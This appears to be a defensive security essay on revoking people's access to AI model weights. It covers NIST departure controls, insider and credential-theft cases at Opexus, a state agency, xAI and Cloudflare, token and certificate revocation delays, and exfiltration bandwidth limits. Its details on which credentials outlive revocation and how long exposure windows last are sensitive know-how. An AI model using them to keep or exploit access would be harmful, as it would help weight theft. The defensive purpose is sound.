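If an access review finds that a former employee can still reach a weight store, the departure procedure has already failed, perhaps months earlier. Three controls in NIST's catalogue cover ending or changing access. PS-4 applies to people who leave, PS-5 to people who change jobs inside the organisation, and AC-2(13) to people who become a serious risk while still employed.

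### PS-4, PS-5 and AC-2(13)

Under PS-4, an organisation must disable a leaver's access within a period it sets and revoke their credentials. It must also hold an exit interview about their continuing duties, collect property such as laptops, hardware keys and badges, and keep access to whatever the person controlled. The last duty is easy to forget, but if the evaluation engineer is the only administrator of a storage account, the company can't safely remove her access until somebody else can run it.

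PS-5 requires the organisation to review whether a transferred person still needs their current access, adjust it to the new job and notify the right people. If the person keeps the old access, having both can be riskier than having either alone. For example, an engineer who moves from writing the code that loads the weights to reviewing it might be able to complete a two-person check alone, unless the software stops people from approving their own changes.

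NIST's control AC-2(13) requires an organisation to disable a person's accounts within a set time of discovering that the person poses a significant risk. It covers people who, on reliable evidence, intend to use their access to do harm, and people through whom an adversary will do harm. The control doesn't depend on the company dismissing anyone, and it can apply to an honest employee whom a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing.

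Each organisation sets its own deadlines for all three controls, as it does for AC-2's departure notices. A one-day deadline may be short enough for the canteen booking system but too long for model weights.

### Seven reasons to remove access

NIST doesn't give a separate procedure for each kind of departure. For people who can reach model weights, a workable set might look like this:

| Trigger | When access to weights should end | Order of steps |
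|---|---|---|
| Resignation | On the day of notice, unless the handover needs it | Remove access to weights and privileged keys; find new owners for scripts and agents; disable everything else on the last day; collect devices |
| Dismissal | Just before the company tells the person | List all their credentials; preserve the logs; disable access; tell them; collect devices |
| Transfer | On the transfer date | New manager states what the job needs; approve that afresh; remove the rest |
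| Long leave | When the leave starts | Suspend grants without deleting them; hand over scripts and agents; ask for a new approval on return |
| Contract end | On the end date, or earlier if the supplier reassigns the person | Set the expiry date when issuing the credential; have the supplier report staff changes; disable access; collect devices |
| Suspended clearance | As soon as the responsible official decides | Disable whatever depended on the clearance; preserve evidence; tell the person; investigate; restore or revoke by a deadline |
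| Change in law | When the law takes effect | Work out whom it covers; suspend their access; resolve doubtful cases; keep a list of what to restore |

Resignation is unusual because the employee knows about it before the company does. Someone who plans to take files can copy them the week before giving notice, so it makes sense to remove access and also check the logs for the previous month or two.

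Contractors' departures are easy to miss. The developer knows when the contract ends, but the supplier may move one of its people to another client before then. Nothing changes on the developer's payroll, and the credential may not expire for months.

NIST advises organisations to consider disabling an employee's accounts before telling them they are dismissed. The main reason is that removing access too late can do more harm than removing it too early. Someone cut off five minutes early sees a failed login and may guess why, but someone who keeps access for five minutes too long may be angry, no longer fear losing their job, and be able to delete or copy anything their accounts can access.

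A company making 50 people redundant need not treat them all as saboteurs. It could let those with only email and a calendar keep them long enough to say goodbye to their colleagues. The decision should probably depend on what each person can reach rather than how managers expect them to react, since managers can misjudge people and the inventory already records the access. Anyone who can reach weights or change access rules should lose that access first, even if the parting is friendly.

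When a manager dismisses someone over a video call, disabling that person's account may also end the call. The manager can use a phone or a meeting link that doesn't need a company login. Before the conversation starts, an administrator should confirm to the manager that access is off, separately for each person being dismissed.

### Opexus: one brother locked out, the other still connected

Opexus, a company in Washington, D.C., provides software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. It employed twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. According to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company discovered Sohaib's conviction and fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

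The times below come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). They are prosecutors' allegations, although a jury has since convicted one brother and the other has pleaded guilty to some of the charges.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February, about 4.50 p.m. | Opexus fires both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account; it also cuts off his remote connection |
| 4.55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells him so |
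| 4.56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database, then issues a command to delete it |
| 4.58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4.59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| By 5.52 p.m. | He has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6.22 to 6.28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |
| 20 February | He tries at least three times to get into a government laptop |
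| 21 February | An accomplice wipes both brothers' company laptops |
| 24 February | Muneeb drives to Texas with an identity card issued by a government agency |

The deletions took 56 minutes, or about 35 seconds per database. Even if Opexus had set and met a one-hour deadline for disabling access, most of the damage could still have happened. The company evidently knew how to disable access on time, because it did so for Sohaib.

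Disabling Muneeb's account at 4.50 would have stopped the deletions but not necessarily the copying, since those files were on a laptop he still had. That is why PS-4 also covers property. Opexus could have collected his government identity card but would have needed the issuing agency to cancel it. An inventory should therefore include credentials that other organisations have issued to the company's staff, with a contact at each one.

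The indictment also describes about 5,400 usernames and passwords that Muneeb took from the company's network and tried on other websites. They belonged to people who used a public portal, so a search for his credentials would not have found them. All those people would have had to change their passwords, including on any other site where they had reused them, to make the stolen ones useless.

Opexus's background checks missed Muneeb and Sohaib's June 2015 guilty pleas because they didn't go back far enough. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that the company said it had checked the previous seven years. It hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024, so the checks reached back only to late 2016 and early 2017. Opexus has since moved to ten-year checks, which would have caught both men when they joined but would miss the same convictions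 in anyone it hired today. CyberScoop notes that an internet search for the brothers' names would have turned up the convictions.

Opexus accepted that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner" and retrained its personnel staff. In February 2026 the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees health, education, labour and pensions, wrote to ask the company why it had not ended both men's access immediately. He noted that Opexus held a certification under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, which requires a policy on screening staff. The Record cites a Bloomberg report that certain agencies permanently lost every public records request from 14 to 18 February.

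Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm. The Justice Department first listed Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The July version of its case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December without specifying which brother it is for.

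### CISA's case of an administrator who had already gone

The former employee need not do anything wrong for old access to cause harm. In February 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee to Access State Government Organization*, an advisory about an unnamed state body. The order of events was roughly this:

1. A network administrator left, but the administrator's account kept working.
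2. The account's password ended up in the hands of an attacker, probably through a separate data breach.
3. The attacker used it to log in to the organisation's remote access service and reached two virtual servers, one of which ran SharePoint, a document-sharing system.
4. The SharePoint server stored the password of a second administrator, whose rights covered the whole network. The attacker probably took it from there.
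5. The attacker ran searches of the user directory, and documents with details of the organisation's users and machines appeared on a dark web market.

Neither administrator account required a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, so the passwords were enough to log in. CISA found no sign that the attacker had moved into the organisation's systems in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

At Opexus, an angry former employee finished deleting databases about an hour after he was dismissed. An open account is also a risk when the person who left is trustworthy. A manager might leave a trusted colleague's account open so that she can answer a question or two after she has gone, but anyone who obtains her password can then use it. Checking accounts against personnel records every night should find an account like this within a day, though that would have been too late to prevent the deletions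 at Opexus.

### The SL5 draft's five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Task Force is trying to adapt government practice for AI developers. In the March 2026 draft of its standard, Thiergart and colleagues give every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The company reviews each position's level every year and whenever the duties change significantly.

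| Level | What the person agrees to | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Standard confidentiality agreement; monitoring | Background disclosure form; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1, with more frequent screening |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | More frequent screening and closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also accepts two-person approval and reports travel | Also interviews with the person and their referees |
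| SenL-5, for custodians of weights | Also follows custodian rules and accepts restrictions after leaving | Most intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months |

If someone's circumstances change at a random moment between screenings, the next screening is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half months at SenL-5. The draft therefore also calls for continuous monitoring, which ranges from periodic criminal record checks at the lower levels to close observation of how custodians use sensitive systems. When risk indicators emerge, a team from information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security can take protective action, including suspending access under AC-2(13).

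A promotion that needs a higher clearance level triggers a new screening. A move to a lower level triggers new access agreements but no screening, which makes sense because the company now needs to trust the person with less. Someone still has to remove the access that came with the old level. For a former SenL-5 custodian, this includes the right to enter the most secure rooms unescorted and to act as the required custodian when two people approve an operation on the weights.

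The draft's personnel section covers position ratings, screening and access agreements. It doesn't include PS-4 or PS-5, but the standard adds to NIST's catalogue, so the ordinary controls would still govern departures and transfers. A separate framework document contains the details of the five levels, including the criteria for judging screening results and the thresholds for starting an investigation. That is a reasonable way to organise a first draft about measures that take years to prepare, but a company couldn't use the draft alone to suspend a custodian now.

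Suspension can also leave a company short of custodians, which might tempt it to delay. Suppose it has four custodians, and its most secure rooms must always have two authorised people present. If one is on leave and the company suspends another, only two remain, and the next illness may stop the work. A developer that wants its managers to act on early warnings needs enough custodians that losing one causes little disruption.

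Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited, because a company can use only sources lawfully open to it. They leave open whether SL5 would need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. This matters as much for removal as for hiring, because a government may learn that a foreign intelligence service has approached one of a developer's engineers and have no established way to tell the company.

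### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

A person can also lose eligibility without any change in their job or behaviour. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees.

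Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which argues for clearer rules on foreign staff, says the company couldn't screen its users by nationality and cut off its own foreign employees too. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access.

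The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, but that it understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It described the weakness as narrow, said it exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and called the order a misunderstanding. Nobody had alleged that any particular employee was untrustworthy.

The inventory's usual ten fields would not have helped much, because they show who holds each credential, who approved it and when it expires, but not the holder's citizenship. A customer account may have only an email address and a payment card, and neither establishes nationality. The only way for the company to include everyone the order might cover was to treat all its customers as covered.

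Employees should be easier to check, because employers in the United States verify every new worker's right to work. But a "nationality" field might still misclassify some of them. Anthropic's statement refers to foreign nationals, while Homeland Security News Wire describes a licence requirement for "foreign persons". Under US export rules, that term generally excludes permanent residents and some refugees and people with asylum. A French engineer with a green card is a foreign national in ordinary speech but not a foreign person under those rules.

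Suppose 21 of a developer's employees and ten administrators at a partner's cloud can reach its model, and the developer receives a similar order.

| Group | People | If it covers all foreign nationals | If it covers "foreign persons" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who are US citizens | 14 | Keep access | Keep access |
| Employees who are permanent residents | 3 | Lose access | Keep access |
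| Employees on work visas | 4 | Lose access | Lose access |
| Partner's administrators, status unknown | 10 | Lose access until checked | Lose access until checked |
| Total who lose access | | 17 | 14 |

Most people who lose access lose it because the developer doesn't know their status. If all ten administrators turn out to be citizens, the true figures are seven and four. AI agents further complicate the count, because an agent has no nationality but may pass the model's answers to someone who is covered. The "launched by" and "acting for" fields would at least show which agents to check.

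*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Adding citizenship to the access inventory seems a poor way to do this. The information is sensitive, many people would be able to see it, and American law restricts employers from treating workers differently because of their citizenship. The personnel department could instead keep the evidence and give the access system only the answer to a question about each person, such as "eligible for model A under order B?", with a date and the name of whoever decided. This would also work if a different order depended on residence or a second passport.

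Before restoring access, a company should check each suspended grant against the current approval record. Some employees may have changed teams or left during the 18 days of the order, and restoring everything from a saved list would bring back access that should have ended.

Developers may face this again, since the settlement covered only those two models. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. Homeland Security News Wire argues for using such help to clear individual foreign employees according to the risk they pose. Access would then depend again on a decision about each person rather than on nationality, and an approval record can include that decision.

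### Who decides that trust is lost?

Since 1995, Executive Order 12968 has let people who lose eligibility for classified US government information challenge the decision. They receive written reasons, as detailed as national security allows, and can request the documents behind them. They can hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appear in person. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

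People who lose clearance have limited rights to challenge the decision. An agency can suspend their access while it investigates, and they can appeal only after its final decision. The head of the agency can withhold a step in the process by certifying that it would reveal classified information. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the board that hears federal workers' employment appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel makes recommendations to the head of the department, who makes the final decision.

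Most private employees in the United States have fewer rights. They are employed "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without notice or a stated reason unless a contract promises more protection or the reason is unlawful, such as discrimination or some kinds of retaliation against whistleblowers.

| | US government clearance | At-will private employment |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes, with national security exceptions | Only if the employer chooses or has agreed to give them |
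| Access to the evidence | On request, with the same exceptions | Usually only through a lawsuit |
| Chance to reply | In writing and in person | At the employer's discretion |
| Appeal | To a panel that includes outsiders to security | No general right |
| Access in the meantime | Usually suspended | Usually gone |

OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026 shows how much can remain in dispute without such a process. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company was investigating a leak about the design of its models after The Information, a technology news site, published a story about OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later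 OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings that began at the same time.

After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI told the Journal that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust", and that the three had earlier accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety.

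The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say they were never told in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. All three had been arguing inside OpenAI for more cooperation on safety across the industry, including against designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

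Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have made public. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing more about its models, and the researchers say they have received no specific written charge to answer. A clearance panel might have reached the same result, but it would have required the investigators to write down their reasons for people outside the security team to examine.

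Wang's case also concerns access records. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, it never did, and in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. An access system should let people give up access themselves and keep a dated record of having done so, which would protect the employee as well as the data.

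A developer could adopt part of the government approach without slowing down urgent action. The security team could suspend someone's access to weights immediately, on suspicion alone, while the person stayed on full pay. Within perhaps ten working days, someone outside the investigation would read the evidence, hear the employee's reply and decide whether to restore access. The company could decide separately about the person's job. It could withhold details from the employee that would expose a source or a method of detection, as governments do, but it would have to show them to the reviewer.

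Giving employees a hearing before dismissal takes some management time and occasionally means paying a guilty employee for two more weeks, but it gives employees less reason to hide mistakes. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but a security team depends on people reporting that they opened an email they shouldn't have, and they are less likely to report it if they expect to be fired without a hearing.

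## How quickly can access actually be cut off?

When a developer suspends a weights custodian, the custodian may not lose access immediately. The suspension has to reach every system he can access, and some of those systems may still accept credentials he obtained earlier. If someone was already using his account to steal, the exposure began before the company knew about it.

### Four delays that add up

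The exposure window is the time during which someone can use access they shouldn't have. It has four parts:

*W* = *N* + *D* + *P* + *L*

- Notice (*N*) runs from the start of the problem until someone who can act hears about it.
- Decision (*D*) is the time that person takes to order the cut-off.
- Propagation (*P*) is the time the order takes to reach the systems that must carry it out.
- Remaining life (*L*) is how long any credential that those systems can't recall keeps working.

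Say a thief copies the evaluation engineer's login token and refresh token at 9.00 a.m. The security team gets an alert at 9.40 and decides at 10.00 to disable her account, which the login service does at 10.05. But the thief got a new one-hour token at 10.04, so he keeps his access until 11.04. He has access for 40 + 20 + 5 + 59 = 124 minutes in total, although disabling the account took only five.

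When an employee leaves on a planned date, the company can cut the first two delays to zero, but a theft has to be detected first. According to NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for US federal agencies, many real cases of token compromise could be detected only by monitoring accounts and examining logs.

### What a disabled account leaves working

As the engineer's three agents showed, disabling an account doesn't necessarily end the access that its owner, or a program acting for her, got by signing in earlier.

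| What survives | Why it may still work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open session | The service recognises the browser and doesn't check with the login service again | Closing the session at that service |
| Access token | The storage system checks the token's signature and expiry date by itself | Expiry, or a warning sent to the storage system |
| Refresh token from an outside service | The outside service has its own accounts | Revoking it there |
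| SSH key, used to log in to servers | Each server may have its own file of accepted keys | Removing the key from every server and closing open connections |
| API key | It often belongs to a project or service account | Disabling it at the system that issued it |
| Cached permission | A service works from an old copy of the group list | The next update, or a forced new sign-in |

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) describes tests of Microsoft's login service by the security firm ERNW. Disabling an account and revoking its refresh tokens doesn't cancel access tokens that the service has already issued, so a thief may have up to 90 more minutes of access. But in earlier tests by Fabian Bader, some ordinary tokens stopped working sooner after an administrator disabled or deleted the account.

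Cached permissions can last longer. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* warns that a change in group membership may take up to a day to reach services such as SharePoint Online. If the company removed the engineer from the evaluation group on Monday afternoon, she might still be able to open the group's documents on Tuesday morning. In urgent cases, Microsoft advises administrators to also revoke the person's sessions, which forces a new check.

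### Checking each token or trusting it until it expires

A storage system can check every token it receives with the login service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out the standard method. The engineer's program presents its token, and the storage system forwards it to the login service. The login service checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and that it is valid for that storage system. It reports the token as active or inactive, and the storage system admits or refuses the program.

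With this method, a revocation takes effect at the next request unless the storage system saves earlier answers, as many systems do to reduce traffic. If the system reuses an answer for five minutes, a token revoked just after a check works for another five minutes. Richer says highly sensitive environments can turn off this caching, but this increases traffic and the load on the server.

Central lookup also makes the storage system depend on the login service. If that service goes down, the storage system must either turn everyone away or admit people without checking. A system that stores weights should turn everyone away, and the company has to accept the interruption. Microsoft doesn't offer central lookup in its Entra ID login service. According to Insinuator, Microsoft's reason is that an extra round trip for every request adds too much overhead at its scale.

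The alternative is a self-contained token, which carries its own permissions, expiry time and signature. The storage system can check all of these without contacting another system, so it keeps working during a login outage but also keeps accepting tokens the company has revoked.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a way to report an unwanted token to the login service. The standard requires support for revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Reporting a self-contained token has no effect at the storage system, because the storage system doesn't check the token with the login service. The login service can stop issuing new tokens, but the holder keeps access until the last one expires.

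At a random moment, a one-hour token has up to 60 minutes left, and 30 on average. The average is too optimistic for planning. If the engineer has five tokens issued at unrelated times, the last to expire has 50 minutes left on average (60 × 5/6). A thief with a refresh token can also get a new access token just before the cut-off and keep access for nearly an hour afterward.

Shortening the lifetime of every token reduces the delay but requires more frequent renewals. Microsoft says it tried this and found that it made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without removing the risk. IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, says organisations should ideally revoke tokens in real time, and that those that can't need to choose token lifetimes carefully.

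### Certificates and their status

Certificates raise the same problem, and most of the experience with it comes from website certificates. When a site's private key leaks, the authority that issued its certificate can revoke the certificate, but the revocation has no effect in a browser that hasn't received it.

The authority can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the certificates it has cancelled. Clients download the list periodically and reject any certificate on it, but a client that never downloads it won't detect revocations. If a client downloads the list once a day, it may take up to 24 hours to detect a revocation, or 12 on average, plus the time the authority takes to publish it.

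A client can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check one certificate at a time. The authority replies that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. Clients should learn of a revocation sooner this way than from a daily list, although they may reuse an earlier answer. If a client accepts a certificate when it gets no answer, a thief who can block the check can keep using a stolen key. If it rejects the certificate, a fault at the authority can take down every site that depends on that authority. Helme points out in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that site owners didn't want their availability to depend on a responder they didn't control.

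Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates by volume, planned to turn off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and rely on revocation lists. De Wet confirms in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that the service is gone. *The Slow Death of OCSP* says the service had been answering about 12 billion requests a day, or 140,000 a second, and that browsers either didn't check OCSP or checked it in a way that added no security.

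Let's Encrypt also introduced certificates that last only six days. heise online's *Let's Encrypt* explains that these don't include an address for either kind of revocation check because a stolen key soon becomes useless. The key can still work for up to 144 hours, or 72 on average. That may be acceptable for a website, but it is too long for an inference server that can use an HSM to unwrap data keys. SPIFFE's one-hour certificates suit that job better.

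Short-lived certificates need an issuer that rarely fails. A program that renews its one-hour certificate halfway through always has at least 30 minutes left, so it can ride out a 20-minute outage at the issuer. After an hour's outage, every certificate has expired. With five-minute tokens renewed halfway through, programs could start losing access after two and a half minutes. Expiry also cuts off access only if somebody stops the renewals, as with the engineer's nightly agent.

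Certificate status checks may still be useful inside a company, even though the web has retreated from them. A developer controls both the issuer of its certificates and the servers that check them, so it can make those servers refuse any certificate whose status they can't confirm. Browser makers, by contrast, would have to impose that rule on millions of sites they don't run.

### Shared Signals and continuous access evaluation

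A login service can also warn other services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final standards for this in September 2025. One, the Shared Signals Framework, delivers security events between systems. Another, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the types of event that one system can send so that another can reduce a user's access.

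Microsoft's implementation is called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Microsoft describes roughly these steps:

1. The user's app has already signed in and received a token.
2. The administrator revokes the sessions, and Entra ID sends an event to the service the app is using, such as SharePoint.
3. The app presents its token, which is still within its stated life.
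4. The service checks the token and looks for any event about that user.
5. It finds one, refuses the request and tells the app to get a new token.
6. The app goes back to Entra ID, which makes the user sign in again.

Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay three times for each combination of service and event, sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused one. SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Network location rules took effect immediately in every measurement. Three trials are too few for precise figures, as Insinuator says, but they show that the mechanism works.

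Limited coverage is a bigger problem. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33, or about 4.5 per cent, supported continuous evaluation. ERNW found no sign of it in Azure Storage or Azure Key Vault, where a developer using Microsoft's cloud might store its encrypted weights and the keys to them. On this evidence, fast revocation would protect the developer's email and documents but not its model.

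Even when a service supports the feature, the app has to request a token that uses it. A thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary token instead, unless the company has tied the refresh token to a particular device. The feature also doesn't cover guest accounts, which contractors or partners may use to sign in.

Continuous evaluation can also make the worst case longer. Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours instead of one because services should receive notice of important events. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 services, but if no event reaches those services, a thief could use a stolen token for more than a day. Insinuator recommends setting a sign-in frequency rule, which brings the lifetime back to between 60 and 90 minutes whatever frequency the administrator chooses.

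Services from different companies also need to agree on details. The OpenID Foundation has drafted a profile for this, but its working group decided on 15 September 2026 to make changes and restart the reviews, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The reviews take 15 days and then 60 days, so the profile can't be final before about the end of November.

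| Mechanism | Longest delay after the order reaches the issuer | How it fails | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central token lookup | None, or the life of a saved answer | A service relies on an old answer | A login outage can stop everyone |
| Self-contained one-hour token | 60 minutes | Nobody can recall it | Low |
| Daily revocation list | About a day | A client doesn't fetch the list | Low, unless clients insist on a fresh list |
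| Certificate status check | The life of a saved answer | A client accepts a certificate when it gets no reply | Strict clients stop when the responder does |
| One-hour certificate | 60 minutes | Nobody stops the renewals | A long issuer outage stops every program |
| Continuous access evaluation (Microsoft) | Up to 15 minutes | No event arrives, and the token may last 28 hours | A mistaken cut-off can take 40 minutes to reverse |

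The 40 minutes in the last row apply to Exchange Online. Microsoft puts the delay at 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams.

### How much can a thief copy in an hour?

Whether a one-hour delay in cutting off access is too long depends on how fast someone can copy the data out. A one-terabyte model, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

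| Outbound speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes | Amount copied in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 4.5 terabytes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 450 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 45 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 4.5 gigabytes |

The 100-gigabyte column follows RAND's advice to assume that the amount worth stealing is at least ten times smaller than the file.

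A one-hour token gives little protection on a fast connection, because the average 30 minutes left on it is enough to copy the whole model twice. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker could copy less than half of one per cent of the model in the full hour. But a 28-hour token would allow 126 gigabytes to be copied at that speed, which is enough for the compressed model. A developer therefore has to set token life and outbound bandwidth together.

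An organization can set a limit on data transfer speed by dividing the smallest amount of data worth stealing by the exposure window. For 100 gigabytes, the limit is about 222 megabits per second if the window is one hour, and about 8 if it is 28 hours. The window has to include the time before anyone notices the thief, because a thief with a refresh token can keep renewing access until then. If that takes a week, the limit falls to about 1.3 megabits per second.

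The limit also has to apply to all outbound traffic combined, or ten stolen accounts could copy ten times as much. Anthropic, for example, limits outbound bandwidth. Moving a model to a new data centre under such a limit would take days or weeks, so legitimate transfers need a separate, approved route. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### Two xAI keys that outlasted the warning

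Better technology shortens the last two delays, but the first two can be much longer. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that somebody had published an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian's automatic scanner alerted the key's holder on 2 March 2025. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly.

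xAI told GitGuardian to submit the problem through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A few hours later, the page containing the key disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity gives no date for the revocation of the key itself.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Marko Elez published a second key on 13 July, in a script called agent.py. Elez worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and had access to sensitive databases at several agencies. The key gave access to at least 52 xAI models, one of them created four days earlier. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, emailed Elez, and the page came down soon afterwards. When KrebsOnSecurity published its report on 14 July, Caturegli said the key still worked. How much longer it worked isn't public.

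(The May report described the first key's holder as a member of xAI's technical staff. The July report called that person a DOGE employee.)

In both reports, the holder was warned and the key continued to work. The keys let people query the models, and neither report suggests that they could be used to copy weights. But a key to a weight store could also keep working after a warning. The person who leaks a key may be embarrassed, on holiday or unsure how to revoke it.

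A developer could shorten this delay by having scanning companies alert its own security team and letting whoever is on duty disable any exposed key without asking its holder. The person on duty could follow the steps in the inventory's "means of revocation" field.

### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services, had the opposite problem. It acted on a warning, but not on every credential.

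In October 2023, intruders broke into the support system of Okta, the company that provides Cloudflare's login service. Cloudflare says another Okta customer, BeyondTrust, had warned Okta on 2 October. But on 18 October, an intruder used a token taken from Okta to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare detected the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. Okta says it notified customers on 19 October and advised them to rotate their credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*.

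Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare rotated all but four of its thousands of leaked credentials. The company missed one service token and three service accounts because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. That belief should have made them easier to revoke, since switching off an unused credential inconveniences nobody.

On 14 November, 26 days after Okta's notice, an intruder began trying the four credentials. The token gave access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its internal wiki and bug reports. One service account had administrative rights there, and the intruder used it to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare found the first one. The intruder later installed a remote-control program called Sliver.

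Cloudflare noticed on 23 November, and all the times below are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:58 | The intruder adds the service account to an administrator group |
| 16:00 | Cloudflare's security team receives an automatic alert |
| 16:12 | Staff begin to investigate |
| 16:35 | They disable the service account |
| 17:23 | They find and disable the account the intruder created |
| 21:31 | They block his known network addresses |
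| 10:44 the next day | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | Staff remove Sliver |

Staff disabled the stolen account reasonably quickly, 35 minutes after the alert, but the intruder remained active for at least another 18 hours because he no longer depended on it. A search limited to company-issued credentials would have missed both the account he created and Sliver. Exposure ends only when staff have closed every route, including any the intruder has added.

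The attacker viewed 120 code repositories and made archives of 76, which Cloudflare treated as stolen. Prince and colleagues say that the attacker didn't reach customer data or the company's global network, and that access controls and hardware security keys stopped the attack from going further. CrowdStrike, a security firm, investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

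Cloudflare then replaced every production credential (more than 5,000), examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and rebuilt every machine in its global network. Much of its technical staff worked on this from 27 November to 5 January.

Rotation on that scale is hard to do perfectly. If each of 5,000 replacements has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the company should expect five failures, and the chance of having none is less than 1 per cent. The company can find the failures by trying every old credential afterwards to confirm that it no longer works. That check would have found the four credentials Cloudflare missed in October, provided Cloudflare also tested the ones it thought were unused.

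### Locking out the people who must respond

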